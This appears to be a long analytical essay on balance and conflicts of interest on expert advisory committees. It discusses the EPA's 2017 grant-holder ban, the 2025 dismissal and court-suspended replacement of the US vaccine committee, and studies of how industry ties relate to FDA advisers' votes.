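The ten scientists are easy to defend on grounds of expertise. Someone who has run primate experiments knows what they can reveal and where a cell culture would fall short. But these scientists have chosen to work with animals, and few of them probably think it unnecessary. People who reject primate research on principle rarely gain such experience. A committee chosen for its knowledge of primate research will therefore tend to favour continuing it, even if nobody intends it to.

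Whether the committee was balanced depends on the population it is compared with. Ten out of 13 may be a fair share if that population is scientists who work with primates or might replace them with alternatives. But it is a poor match for the committee's questions, which were mostly about alternatives, and it does not show how the wider public regards animal research. The Academies could have improved the balance without giving up expertise by appointing more specialists in alternatives. They could also have looked for scientists who had stopped working with primates, since they have the knowledge without the usual commitment to that work.

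AI panels face a similar difficulty. People who have trained the most capable models know things that outsiders don't, but they have also decided that building such models is worthwhile.

### False balance and shared error

Critics of balancing viewpoints usually object that it can misrepresent the science. Suppose 97 percent of the specialists in a field accept a conclusion and 3 percent reject it. If a committee of 12 gives each side six seats, readers will think the question is open. The dissenters can also block or weaken any conclusion that needs general agreement. This gives a company or government that wants delay a reason to support a small opposition, since even a small one gets half the seats.

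Proportional seats would avoid this but would usually exclude the minority completely. If a body drew 12 members at random from this field, where 3 percent of experts dissent, the committee would have no dissenter about 69 percent of the time (0.97^12).

The reply to the false-balance objection is that such a committee can't detect an error that its members share. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out when people pool their judgments, but common ones do not. In a simple statistical model, each of *n* members makes an estimate with the same error variance σ², and any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average estimate is then

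σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and 12 members reduce the variance to a twelfth. If ρ is 0.5, they reduce it only to about 54 percent, and even a thousand members can't bring it below half. Choosing members because they agree is likely to raise ρ, and it also makes their agreement less informative, since the selection determined what most of them would say. This applies to the Climate Working Group as much as to a committee chosen from the majority.

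In the model, a dissenter whose errors differ from those of the other members can still make the committee's average worse if those errors are much larger. The reply is strongest for dissenters who know the evidence and have specific objections to it, and weak for those who only bring a different conclusion.

It can be hard to tell at the time which kind of dissenter someone is. In 1980 the Academies' Food and Nutrition Board said that Americans did not need to eat less cholesterol and saturated fat except to keep a normal weight. According to Goozner and Maudlin, the press condemned the report as radically at odds with prevailing scientific opinion and revealed that three members were food company officials and two had consulted for egg producers. The Academies overhauled the board. The US dietary guidelines for 2015 to 2020 dropped the numerical limit on cholesterol but kept the one on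 saturated fat. The board's position on cholesterol was therefore plausible, although its members' industry ties gave readers good reason to doubt its advice on both.

Much of the conflict between these two arguments comes from treating seats as votes. A committee can include one or two well-informed dissenters without giving them half the seats, and it can state in its report how much of the evidence and how many members support each conclusion. It can also send the draft to critics and publish its replies. The scientists who criticized the Climate Working Group's report did so only after the EPA had cited it. If a few of them had been members or reviewers, the group would have had to answer their objections while writing the report.

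### Fields without a settled majority

The false-balance objection depends on a consensus that a committee could misstate. It is much weaker where experts are divided. If opinion splits 40, 35 and 25 percent among three positions, a committee of 12 can give them five, four and three seats. The committee then includes every position and roughly matches each one's share of expert opinion, which it could not do if the split were 97 to 3.

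It can be difficult to determine what share of experts holds each view. Journals, university departments and professional societies give a rough idea of who the experts are in a mature field, but the boundary of a new field is disputed, and moving it can change which view is in the majority. A panel on the risks of advanced AI might draw on people who build the models, computer security specialists, economists or social scientists, and each choice could produce a different distribution of opinion. Views may also change between a panel's appointment and its report.

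This gives the appointing official a lot of power. Under the approach in *Cargill*, a court would probably accept any plausible definition of the field, and a challenger would have trouble proving bias without an agreed midpoint to measure it against. The official could still count regions or genders, as the IPCC does, but that would not show whether the members disagreed about the risks.

A body could limit this power by publishing, before it chooses anyone, the main disagreements it wants the panel to cover and the groups of experts it will search. It would later record where each member stood on those disagreements when appointed. Outsiders could then check the membership against a standard that the body had set before it knew the names. The final report should also give the spread of the members' judgments, because a single agreed conclusion would hide the division that the panel was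 chosen to reflect.

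## Who appoints the members and enforces the rules

Whoever applies a body's rules on conflicts and balance usually has a stake in its advice. A minister may want support for a policy, and an academy may want agencies to keep paying for its studies. The head of the EPA forced out scientific advisers in 2017, and the US health secretary forced out vaccine advisers in 2025, both in the name of independence. Judges struck down the EPA's decision. In the vaccine case, a judge suspended the appointments of 13 of the replacements but did not reinstate the dismissed advisers.

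### Four ways to appoint

| | Who proposes candidates | Who chooses members | Who judges conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **National Academies** | Staff, members and outsiders | The Academies' officers | The Academies' staff and officers |
| **IPCC authors** | Governments and observer organisations | The elected scientists who lead the working group | The same elected scientists |
| **EMA's human medicines committee** | National governments | National governments | EMA's staff |
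| **US vaccine committee (ACIP)** | Applicants, screened by a steering committee | The health secretary | Officials in the secretary's department |

At the National Academies, the agency that pays for a study neither chooses the committee nor rules on its members' conflicts. The 1997 amendment protects this separation by barring agencies from using a report from a committee they managed or controlled. A sponsor that dislikes a member can complain but can't dismiss anyone. The weakness is that the Academies judge their own appointments, so critics who want an outside ruling must go to court.

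Governments and scientists share the job of choosing who serves on the IPCC. A government can decline to nominate a researcher it dislikes, but it can't appoint its own candidate to write a chapter. Governments have more influence over the leaders, whom they elect. In 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist sent the White House a memo asking whether the chair, the atmospheric chemist Robert Watson, could be replaced. In 2002 the US government backed Rajendra Pachauri against Watson, and Watson lost. The memo doesn't show why governments voted as they did, but electing the chair gives lobbyists an opportunity to influence the choice by lobbying governments.

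National governments choose the members of EMA's medicines committee, but EMA's secretariat decides which discussions each member must miss, so a minister who appoints a friendly expert can't also waive that expert's conflict of interest. At WHO, by contrast, the secretariat both picks the experts for a meeting and reads their declarations of interest.

On most US federal committees, the head of the agency appoints the members and can remove them, and the ethics officials who check their forms work for the same person. This gives critics reason to distrust a ruling that clears a member. Mialon, Serodio and colleagues (2022), in *Conflicts of interest for members of the US 2020 dietary guidelines*, compiled the food and drug industry ties of a 20-member committee appointed by the health and agriculture departments. Kraak (2023), in *Examining Conflicts of Interest for Professional Service*,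 replied that the study had presented these ties out of context, so readers couldn't assess the risk, and cited the findings of the ethics office at the agriculture department, which had helped appoint the committee. The critics weren't disinterested either, since one of the study's authors worked for the Nutrition Coalition, a group that campaigns to change the guidelines.

### The EPA's ban on grant-holders

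On 31 October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, issued a directive that barred anyone with a current EPA grant from the agency's advisory committees. He argued that advisers could not be independent of an agency that funded their research, and told scientists to choose between their grants and their committee seats. The EPA said members of three science committees had received $77 million in its grants over three years while serving.

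The directive exempted state, tribal and local government agencies with EPA grants. It had no equivalent ban for employees of companies that the EPA regulates. Those employees remained subject to the ordinary federal rules, under which an official considers each person's interests and the matter at hand.

Pruitt's concern had some basis, since a scientist whose laboratory depends on an agency may hesitate to criticize it. Mine owners had made a similar complaint about NIOSH's advisers in the 1990s. Critics of the directive answered that outside scientists review EPA grant applications in open competition, which limits the agency's ability to reward loyalty. White House guidance on peer review had said in 2004 that winning such a grant generally should not cast doubt on a scientist's advice on other projects.

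The exemption for state officials is harder to defend. A state environmental agency can depend on EPA money as much as a university laboratory does, and EPA regulations also bind it directly. If EPA funding compromises an adviser, state officials should have been among the first excluded.

Robyn Wilson, who studies risk and decision-making at Ohio State University, refused to give up either the grant or the seat, and the EPA removed her. Lianne Sheppard, a biostatistician at the University of Washington, gave up her role on a grant to stay. Pruitt chose Michael Honeycutt, the head of toxicology at Texas's environmental agency, to chair the Science Advisory Board, and appointed new members from an oil company and the chemical industry's trade association. In 2019 the GAO reported that the share of academics on the board had fallen by more than 20 percentage points, and that the EPA had skipped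 the step in its own appointment process where staff record why they recommend each candidate. The EPA had excluded a whole class of scientists for conflicts of interest, but the GAO found that ethics officials had not signed nearly a quarter of the financial disclosure forms used to check members' individual interests.

Scientists and advocacy groups challenged the directive in several courts. In *NRDC v. EPA*, decided in New York in February 2020, Judge Denise Cote ruled that the EPA had given no good reason for abandoning its long practice of letting grant-holders serve. She cancelled the ban in April, and the EPA did not appeal. The same month, in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*, the federal appeals court in Washington revived another challenge that a lower court had dismissed. Judge David Tatel wrote that an agency must acknowledge and explain a change in policy, and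 that the EPA had not explained why it no longer trusted grant-holders to give independent advice.

Both courts objected to the lack of explanation for the ban. Neither held that a research grant can never be a conflict, so a better-reasoned ban might have survived. The ban had been in force for more than two years, and cancelling it did not bring back the scientists who had left.

In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed every member of the Science Advisory Board and of the committee on air quality, more than 40 people. He said that the grant ban and other policies had damaged the committees' integrity. In January 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed their successors.

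### The removal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on which vaccines Americans should receive. Its recommendations have legal force in some areas; for example, most health insurers must cover recommended vaccines without charge. On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members.

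In a Wall Street Journal article that HHS, the health department, republished, Kennedy said that "persistent conflicts of interest" had plagued the committee and that it had become a rubber stamp. He cited a 2000 House investigation, which found that four of the eight members who voted on rotavirus vaccine guidelines in 1997 had ties to companies developing rival products. He also cited a 2009 inspector-general report that found omissions in 97 percent of disclosure forms.

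Kennedy didn't name a conflict for any of the 17 in the article. He wrote that most members had received substantial funding from drug companies but probably weren't corrupt. He said the problem was their "immersion in a system of industry-aligned incentives and paradigms". That describes a shared outlook, which most bodies would treat as bias and balance with other views. HHS gave a further reason in a press release (2025). The Biden administration had appointed 13 of the members in 2024, which would have kept its successor from choosing a majority until 2028.

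#### What the records show

*Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025) used the department's database of disclosures to calculate the share of ACIP's voting members with a reported conflict across 99 voting meetings from 2000 to 2024.

| Average share of voting members | 2000–2007 | 2008–2015 | 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any reported conflict** | 27.8% | 13.1% | 6.2% |
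| **Research support** | 17.1% | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| **Trial safety boards and similar work** | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| **Consulting** | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| **Shares, royalties or ownership** | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| **Recused** | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.1% |

Kennedy's criticism fits the first of these periods well. More than a quarter of the members at a typical meeting reported a conflict, and almost nobody recused themselves. By the last period, an average meeting had 13.6 voting members and fewer than one reported conflict. Most of the remaining conflicts involved research funding, and recusals had become more common.

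The figures may even be too high. Kanter explained to USC Schaeffer that the database includes past ties and others that the government may not have considered conflicts, such as industry support for general research on insurance coverage of vaccines. But the figures exclude ties that members left off their forms, and such omissions were the inspector general's main complaint. Peter Lurie, a co-author of the study, is president of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, which criticized the National Academies for industry ties in 2006. He agreed with Kennedy that conflicts of interest matter, but said they weren't present at substantial levels on the health department's vaccine committees.

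Only one of the 17 members Kennedy dismissed had reported potential conflicts, according to Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted*. She specialized in children's infectious diseases, had run vaccine trials, and had recused herself from discussions and decisions on vaccines related to her research. Even a rule that excluded everyone with a declared interest would have justified removing only her.

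#### The replacements

Kennedy named the first new members two days after the dismissals. Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, compares this with the usual procedure, which took about two years. Under that procedure, CDC staff emailed some 30 medical and public health organisations and other contacts to ask for candidates. Applicants sent in a CV, letters of recommendation and ethics forms, and a steering committee reviewed them in depth.

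Kennedy made the first appointments less than four months after taking office, so the new process can't have taken longer than that. The department published no call for nominations in the Federal Register and bypassed its own year-round online application system. It also removed outside medical societies from the working groups that review evidence for ACIP, on the grounds that they were "special interest groups".

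The new committee voted to advise against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal and to stop routinely recommending COVID-19 vaccines. In December, it voted 8 to 3 to leave the hepatitis B vaccine for newborns up to parents if the mother had tested negative for the virus.

#### The lawsuit

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in July 2025 over an earlier change to vaccine advice. In November they added a claim that the new committee broke the Federal Advisory Committee Act's balance rule. The government replied that all the members had advanced degrees and came from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds.

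On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal district judge in Massachusetts, ruled that the medical groups were likely to win. He relied on *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler*, a case about the EPA's grant ban in which the regional appeals court held that judges can enforce the balance rule. Murphy wrote that an agency may strike many different balances, but that the result has to be fair given the committee's task.

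Murphy took the standard from ACIP's own charter and membership plan, which call for expertise in vaccines or immunization. He found that, even on a generous reading, only six of the 15 members then serving had meaningful vaccine experience. Two of the six had joined after the groups asked for the order, and he assumed they were qualified. That left four of the 13 members whose appointments the groups had challenged. The others included a psychiatrist, an emergency physician and a pediatric cardiologist, who might all be excellent in their fields. In his view, people without vaccine expertise couldn't represent the range of opinion among vaccine experts.

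The judge suspended the 13 appointments, every vote the new committee had taken, and a reduced childhood vaccination schedule that the CDC had issued in January without consulting ACIP. He did not decide whether the previous members had conflicts of interest, and he did not reinstate them.

The government had asked Murphy to suspend only as many appointments as balance required. He refused because choosing which members to block would have let the court design the committee. A lawyer who opposes the ruling complained in *We’ve Asked the First Circuit to Unfreeze Federal Vaccine Policy* (2026) that it never defines the balance that new appointments must meet. The complaint is only partly fair, because Murphy did point to the expertise listed in the charter and to the procedure the department had skipped. But he didn't say how many vaccine experts would be enough.

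The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 appointments. Woodward and Zorn told the appeals court in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". At the 6 October hearing, Chief Judge David Barron said that Murphy's order didn't explain why the law authorised him to block the appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). No decision had been reported by early December.

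ACIP did not meet between the March ruling and the October hearing. The administration says that the committee lacks a quorum without the 13, and that courts might block new appointees too. *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) reported in September that the FDA had approved a new flu vaccine that did well in tests on older adults, but that the CDC's process for recommending vaccines had stopped. Medical societies have published their own advice. Jason Goldman, a past president of the American College of Physicians, called this a "Band-Aid" at IDWeek 2026, an infectious disease conference, and said the societies lacked the resources to replace the committee (*ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved*, IDSA Reporter, 2026).

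### How a conflict rule becomes a power to choose

Pruitt and Kennedy each decided what counted as a conflict of interest and also filled the seats they had declared compromised by conflicts. Pruitt treated one type of funding as disqualifying but not others. Kennedy went further and treated an entire profession's outlook as a conflict.

A broad definition of conflict of interest gives the appointing official more freedom to choose members for their views when most experts have ties to industry, even though the rule looks strict. Suppose 16 of 20 qualified experts have some tie. If every tie disqualifies, the official can lawfully reject any of the 16 or grant exceptions to those whose views are convenient. If most experts have no ties, the same rule leaves less room for manipulation because the official has fewer people to reject or exempt.

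Officials can use the rules differently even when the written text barely changes, as happened with the ACIP removals. American Action Forum's *Federal Advisory Committees* notes that the 2025 executive order HHS cited in support of the removals closely follows the language and principles of the existing law.

Defining conflicts of interest narrowly doesn't fully solve the problem, because an official can create a one-sided panel without using a conflict rule. The energy secretary, for example, picked five like-minded scientists for the Climate Working Group. Elected governments are also entitled to choose many of their advisers, and a new government can reasonably complain if its predecessor filled most of the seats shortly before leaving. But an official can make that complaint openly, without accusing individual scientists of conflicts that don't appear in the records.

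### Safeguards against the appointer

Fixed terms are supposed to stop an official from replacing advisers who give unwelcome advice. They did not protect the ACIP members, because the secretary could dismiss them before their terms ended. A term protects a member only if removal requires a reason specific to that person, such as an undeclared interest or repeated absence. Terms also need to be staggered, or one government can lock in its choices. If a 17-member committee replaced about four members a year, a new administration would have a majority in its third year. The Biden administration made 13 appointments in a single year, far above that rate.

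A duty to publish reasons has had more effect, since the lack of an explanation helped defeat both the EPA ban and the ACIP appointments. The duty would be stricter if officials had to give reasons for each member. Kennedy could call a whole committee "plagued" by conflicts in one article, but he would have struggled to write a separate finding for each of the 17 members when only one had reported a conflict. This safeguard is limited because officials learn to write better reasons.

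Appointers can also rewrite the documents a court would use to judge them. Federal regulations used to require advisory committees to have a plan for balanced membership, but the government dropped that requirement in December 2025. ACIP still had its plan, so Murphy could use it. According to IDSA Reporter, the department gave ACIP a new charter in June 2026, which Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, said narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines. A rule is better protected from appointers if it is in a statute than if it is in a charter they sign.

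Independent review by courts has been slow and crude. Murphy ruled nine months after the ACIP dismissals, when the new members had already changed several national recommendations. The ruling then left the country without a working committee. A reviewer outside the appointing department could act sooner if the law required its agreement before a member could be removed over a conflict of interest. To decide, it would need only the member's declaration and the body's definition of a conflict. The reviewer should not be able to choose the replacement, since that would recreate the problem in another office.

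An outside body could nominate replacement members. ACIP's steering committee and its network of medical organisations came close to this, but their role was advisory, so the secretary could ignore them. A National Academies committee once proposed that an outside organisation screen nominations for the dietary guidelines committee. Such an arrangement would bind a minister only if the law required the minister to choose from the organisation's list.

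But nominators have interests too. Medical societies represent doctors, whom vaccine policy affects directly, and a society of AI researchers would include many company employees. A body can reduce this risk by taking nominations from several kinds of organisation, so that no single group controls the list, and by requiring more names than there are seats, so that the minister still has a choice. Even then, a minister can leave a committee idle by appointing nobody. HHS is taking nominations for ACIP until 31 December 2026, but the process does not require the secretary to choose well-qualified candidates or to fill the seats by a particular date.

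## Whether financial ties change experts' votes

A conflict rule can be justified without proof that money changes advice, but how strict it should be depends partly on how large the effect is. The best evidence comes from the FDA, because its transcripts record both how committee members voted and which ties they declared. In several studies, members with ties voted for drugs slightly more often than other members. The difference was larger among members tied only to the company whose drug was under review, and largest among those who sat on that company's advisory boards. Even so, removing everyone with a tie would rarely have changed a committee's decision.

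### Removing members with ties

In 2005 an FDA committee considered whether three painkillers, Celebrex, Bextra and Vioxx, were too risky to sell. Ten of its members had ties to drug companies. They voted 9 to 1 to keep Bextra on the market and 9 to 1 to let Vioxx return, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The full committee voted 17 to 13 in favor of Bextra and 17 to 15 in favor of Vioxx. Without those ten members, it would have voted 12 to 8 against Bextra and 14 to 8 against Vioxx. It would still have supported Celebrex, since only one member voted to withdraw it.

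Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004 to find out whether such cases were common. Lurie worked for Public Citizen at the time. At 73 percent of the meetings, at least one voting member or consultant declared a financial tie. Members recused themselves in only about 1 percent of cases.

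At 76 meetings, the committee took a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug, and at 43 of these at least one voter had a financial tie. Excluding the voters with ties would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but it would not have changed the result at any meeting. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that supporters of the FDA praised the study as proof that the agency's conflict rules were working.

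The 31 meetings are limited evidence of bias because many votes were unanimously in favour of the drug, and removing any two people from a 12 to 0 vote reduces the margin. The study found no reversals in 43 meetings, but the true rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. It also left out votes on general questions, where financial ties were more common, so it would have excluded the painkiller vote even if that meeting had fallen within the study period.

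The FDA then paid a research firm to extend the study to early 2008 and to committees on vaccines and medical devices. Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009), in *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, found seven meetings where the outcome would have changed. Four majorities would have become deadlocks, and two deadlocks would have become majorities. The seventh change would have reversed a 9 to 6 vote in 2007 that the benefits of the flu vaccine FluMist outweighed its risks for some young children.

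Both studies also compared members who attended the same meeting. In the table, a relative risk of 1.10 means members with a tie were 10 percent more likely to vote for the product. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, and a range that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

| | Lurie and colleagues | Ackerley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Meetings with a vote on a product** | 76 | 172 |
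| **Relative risk, tie to the product's maker** | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) |
| **Relative risk, tie to a competitor** | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) |
| **Relative risk, any tie** | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 1.07 (0.95–1.21) |
| **Outcomes changed by removing members with ties** | 0 of 43 | 7 of 139 |

Oddly, members with ties to a competitor seemed to favour the product. In the larger sample, they cast 95 votes for it, compared with about 83 expected from their colleagues' votes. The FDA argued that these members were voting against their own financial interests, so the results were evidence against the charge of bias. Lurie and colleagues suggested instead that a tie to any drug company might indicate a generally favourable attitude to industry. They had only 11 usable meetings where someone had a tie to the drug's maker, too few to conclude much about the ties that worry people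 most.

Neither study could measure the effect of the most serious conflicts, because the FDA had already kept members who had them out of the meetings. The results apply only to ties the agency had judged acceptable.

### Ties to one company and ties to several

In these two studies, a member who worked for both a drug's maker and its competitor counted in both groups. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) separated such members from those with ties only to the maker. Its sample was much larger, with 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Pham-Kanter, an economist, later studied the records of the vaccine committee that Kennedy dismissed, under the name Genevieve Kanter.

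Pham-Kanter reported odds ratios, which compare the odds that a member with financial ties votes in favor of the drug's maker with the odds for a member without ties. The percentages below convert each ratio into a chance of voting yes, assuming that members without ties have a 50% chance.

| Tie | Odds ratio | Chance of a yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1 | 50% |
| **Only to the drug's maker** | 1.49 (p = 0.03) | 60% |
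| **To the maker and its competitors** | 1.16 (p = 0.48) | 54% |
| **Seat on an advisory board for the maker only** | 4.97 (p = 0.005) | 83% |

Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2016) summarises a study in which committee members who owned part of a drug's maker, or gave paid talks for that company alone, were more likely to vote in the drug's favour. Members who had received speaking or similar fees from both the maker and its competitors were less likely to support the drug than members with no ties.

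The contrast matters because many conflict rules treat each additional tie as an additional problem. But an adviser with five clients depends less on any one of them than an adviser with a single client does, and a vote that helps one client may hurt another. Pham-Kanter's results fit this explanation better than the idea that ties merely reveal a pro-industry attitude. If ties only revealed attitude, people who work for many companies should favour new drugs at least as much as people who work for one.

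The evidence for a difference between exclusive and multiple ties is fairly weak. Only one of the two estimates is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that they differ. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.4 for the difference, so it could easily be due to chance. The advisory board result is stronger but very imprecise, since its p-value implies that the odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 15.

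Ties to several companies would also offer little protection when those companies all want the same answer. An adviser to three makers of similar painkillers has competing loyalties when the committee compares the drugs, but not when it considers withdrawing all three.

### Why decisions rarely change

Members with financial ties can vote very differently from their colleagues and still leave a committee's decisions almost unchanged. Suppose a committee has 15 members who vote independently, and a drug needs eight votes to win. Two members have ties to its maker, which is close to the median share of members with a tie in Pham-Kanter's data (13 percent). These two can affect the result only if the other 13 split 7 to 6 either way. The drug wins regardless of their votes if eight or more of the others support it, and loses regardless if five or fewer do.

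The table gives the chance that the committee backs the drug.

| Chance of a yes vote without a tie | Chance of a yes vote with a tie | No members with ties | 2 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **80%** | 90% | 99.6% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| **50%** | 60% | 50% | 54% | 66% |
| **50%** | 85% | 50% | 65% | 95% |

In the first row, most members already favor the drug, and the two members' ties change about one decision in 600. A study of 76 meetings would almost certainly miss this, although each tie raises a member's chance of voting yes by ten percentage points. The third row uses an effect about as large as the one Pham-Kanter found for advisory boards. When opinion is evenly divided and eight members have such ties, the panel's chance of voting yes rises from about 50% to nearly 100%.

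Lurie's finding that no outcome changed therefore applies to committees where few members had ties and most votes were lopsided. It would be a mistake to apply it to a field where most experts have ties and disagree about the answer. The painkiller committee was closer to that situation, because ten of its members had ties and the vote among the others was close.

The example also leaves out persuasion. A respected member may change colleagues' minds during the discussion, and excluding that member's vote afterwards doesn't undo the influence. The EU's judges had the same concern about the experts in the Hopveus case.

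If financial ties reversed an advisory committee's vote, it would usually matter, because the FDA's decisions usually agree with those votes. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023), a study of 409 meetings, found that 88 percent of the agency's decisions between 2010 and 2021 agreed with its committees' votes.

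### Influence, selection and skill

A company may change an expert's mind by paying for advice, but it may also choose experts who already agree with it. A cardiologist who thinks a new drug is promising is more likely to join its maker's advisory board, and would probably vote for the drug even if the company had never paid her. Pham-Kanter's results can't distinguish this kind of selection from influence. To separate the two, researchers would need to follow the same experts before and after they acquired a tie, or find ties that arose more or less by chance.

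Selection is easiest to see among members of the public who speak at FDA meetings. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, found mixed evidence about members' votes, but speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Lurie and colleagues had counted 47 cases in which a drug's sponsor flew a speaker to a meeting, and sponsors have little reason to fund a critic's travel.

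The distinction affects which remedy will work. If payments change people's views, an adviser who gives up a consultancy may become more impartial over time. If companies pay people who already agree with them, the adviser will vote the same way without the consultancy, and the committee needs members with other views.

Even if financial ties were proven to influence votes, that wouldn't show the votes were wrong, because nobody knows the correct answer when a committee votes. In *FDA Advisory Committees*, Golec and Cooper (2015) tried to get around this by comparing about 5,700 votes with the FDA's final decisions and with stock market reactions. Members with ties were around 40 percent less likely than others to disagree with an FDA decision to approve a drug. Golec and Cooper concluded that excluding members with ties might make committees worse.

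Neither benchmark is very good. The FDA decides after hearing the committee's advice, and someone who voted for every drug would never disagree with an approval. However, Golec and Cooper found no sign that members with ties were generally more inclined to favour approval. Investors try to predict the vote, so their lack of surprise may show only that the vote was predictable. The university centre that published the report accepts corporate donations, and a Pfizer lawyer sat on the board that reviewed its research.

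The evidence that ties and expertise go together is stronger. In Kyle and Camara's *Experts and Financial Ties*, FDA advisers with industry ties had published more and won more federal research grants than other advisers. Kyle and Camara used a statistical model to separate skill from bias, and found that ties were associated with both greater skill and more votes for approval. Removing the ties would have had only a small effect on the votes.

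In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Riskind (2019) found that the direction of the effect depended on how a conflict was defined. Members with conflicts under the FDA's narrow measure were slightly more likely to vote for approval, while those with conflicts under a broader measure were less likely to. After a 2007 law restricted waivers, members' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval became more common. But this compares two periods, and the drugs under review may also have changed.

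All these studies also miss some ties. Only two members of the FDA's panels on COVID-19 vaccines in late 2020 were reported to have conflicts, but The BMJ searched public databases and published papers and found others with significant financial links. When researchers count such people as independent, members with and without ties look more alike than they are, which can hide a real difference in how they vote. Patient and consumer representatives may also have indirect ties through advocacy groups that drug companies fund. The FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to those of scientists, according to *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026).

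### Newer studies and guideline panels

Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021) found no association between financial ties and votes on the FDA's committee on gastrointestinal drugs. Their paper, *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug*, analysed 476 votes from 34 meetings between 1998 and 2018. Only 33 of the votes came from members with a tie to the drug's maker. The odds ratio was 1.18 (confidence interval 0.56 to 2.39), so the study can't rule out an effect as large as Pham-Kanter's. Khan and colleagues suggest that stricter rules may have reduced industry's influence, and mention two other studies with recent data that found no association.

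In the broadest review, *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (2020), Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues combined studies of how often advisory committees, medical guidelines and medical articles recommended a drug or device.

| What the studies compared | Sample | Relative risk of a favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| **Votes of individual committee members** | 17,816 votes | 1.14 (1.07–1.21) |
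| **Committee recommendations** | 629 reports | 1.20 (0.99–1.45) |
| **Clinical guidelines** | 86 guidelines | 1.26 (0.93–1.69) |
| **Narrative reviews** | 457 articles | 1.20 (0.97–1.49) |
| **Editorials and other opinion pieces** | 284 articles | 2.62 (0.91–7.55) |

Every estimate points in the same direction, and combining the four kinds of document gives a relative risk of 1.26 (1.09–1.44). But the results for guidelines alone are compatible with no effect. Nejstgaard and colleagues judged the methods inadequate overall in 20 of the 21 studies they reviewed. In 15 studies, the documents with and without conflicts could differ in other ways, such as the drugs or patients they covered. If a disease has one good drug, most specialists may have worked with its maker and most guidelines will recommend it, even if the money influenced nobody. Comparing members at the same meeting avoids this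 problem, because they all vote on the same drug.

Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* advises readers to rely mainly on guidelines whose authors have no financial conflicts. This is sensible when such a guideline exists and is as good as the alternatives, but the evidence doesn't show that every guideline written by people with financial conflicts is biased.

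### Payments after the vote

Most conflict rules cover present and past ties, but a company can also pay an adviser after the vote. For a 2018 investigation in Science, the journalist Charles Piller looked up payments to 107 doctors who had voted on 28 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014. Federal records for 2013 to 2016 showed that 40 of the doctors had received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the drugs' makers or competitors. Of these, 26 received more than $100,000 and seven more than $1 million.

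In 2010, a committee voted 7 to 1 for Brilinta, AstraZeneca's drug to prevent blood clots. AstraZeneca and companies with similar drugs later paid the cardiologist Jonathan Halperin, who had voted for the drug, more than $200,000 for consulting, fees and travel. AstraZeneca also declared nearly $2 million in research funding tied to Halperin, who said the money went to Duke University for a large study of Brilinta. He denied that the prospect of money had influenced the vote but agreed that expected rewards could create bias.

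These payments raise a reasonable suspicion, but the investigation doesn't show that they rewarded votes. Leading cardiologists attract both FDA invitations and consulting work, so many would have received money from these companies without serving on a committee. Some of the money came from competitors, which had no obvious reason to reward a vote for a rival's drug. Because Piller studied only approved drugs, most of the advisers had probably voted yes, leaving few no voters to compare them with. A better test would compare the later payments of yes and no voters on the same committee, allowing for what each had earned before the vote.

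The investigation has stronger evidence about ties that already existed. Of the 17 highest-paid advisers, 11 had acknowledged in journal articles that they received support from competitors around the time of a meeting or in the year before it, and five of them had also received support from the drug's maker. The FDA had not publicly noted any of these ties. Some advisers said they had declared the ties to the agency, so it may have known about them and decided they didn't matter.

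An advisory body could ask members to accept no money from affected companies for a period after they serve. Halperin noted that some medical organisations already ask this of people who write their guidelines. The FDA asks advisers about prospective employers but not about payments they expect. A waiting period would cost some experts a lot of income, and the evidence on later payments is too weak to estimate how much bias the rule would prevent. Still, 47 of 118 advisers, including 11 government scientists, took less than $800 from industry after serving, which means many experts could accept such a rule without losing much income.

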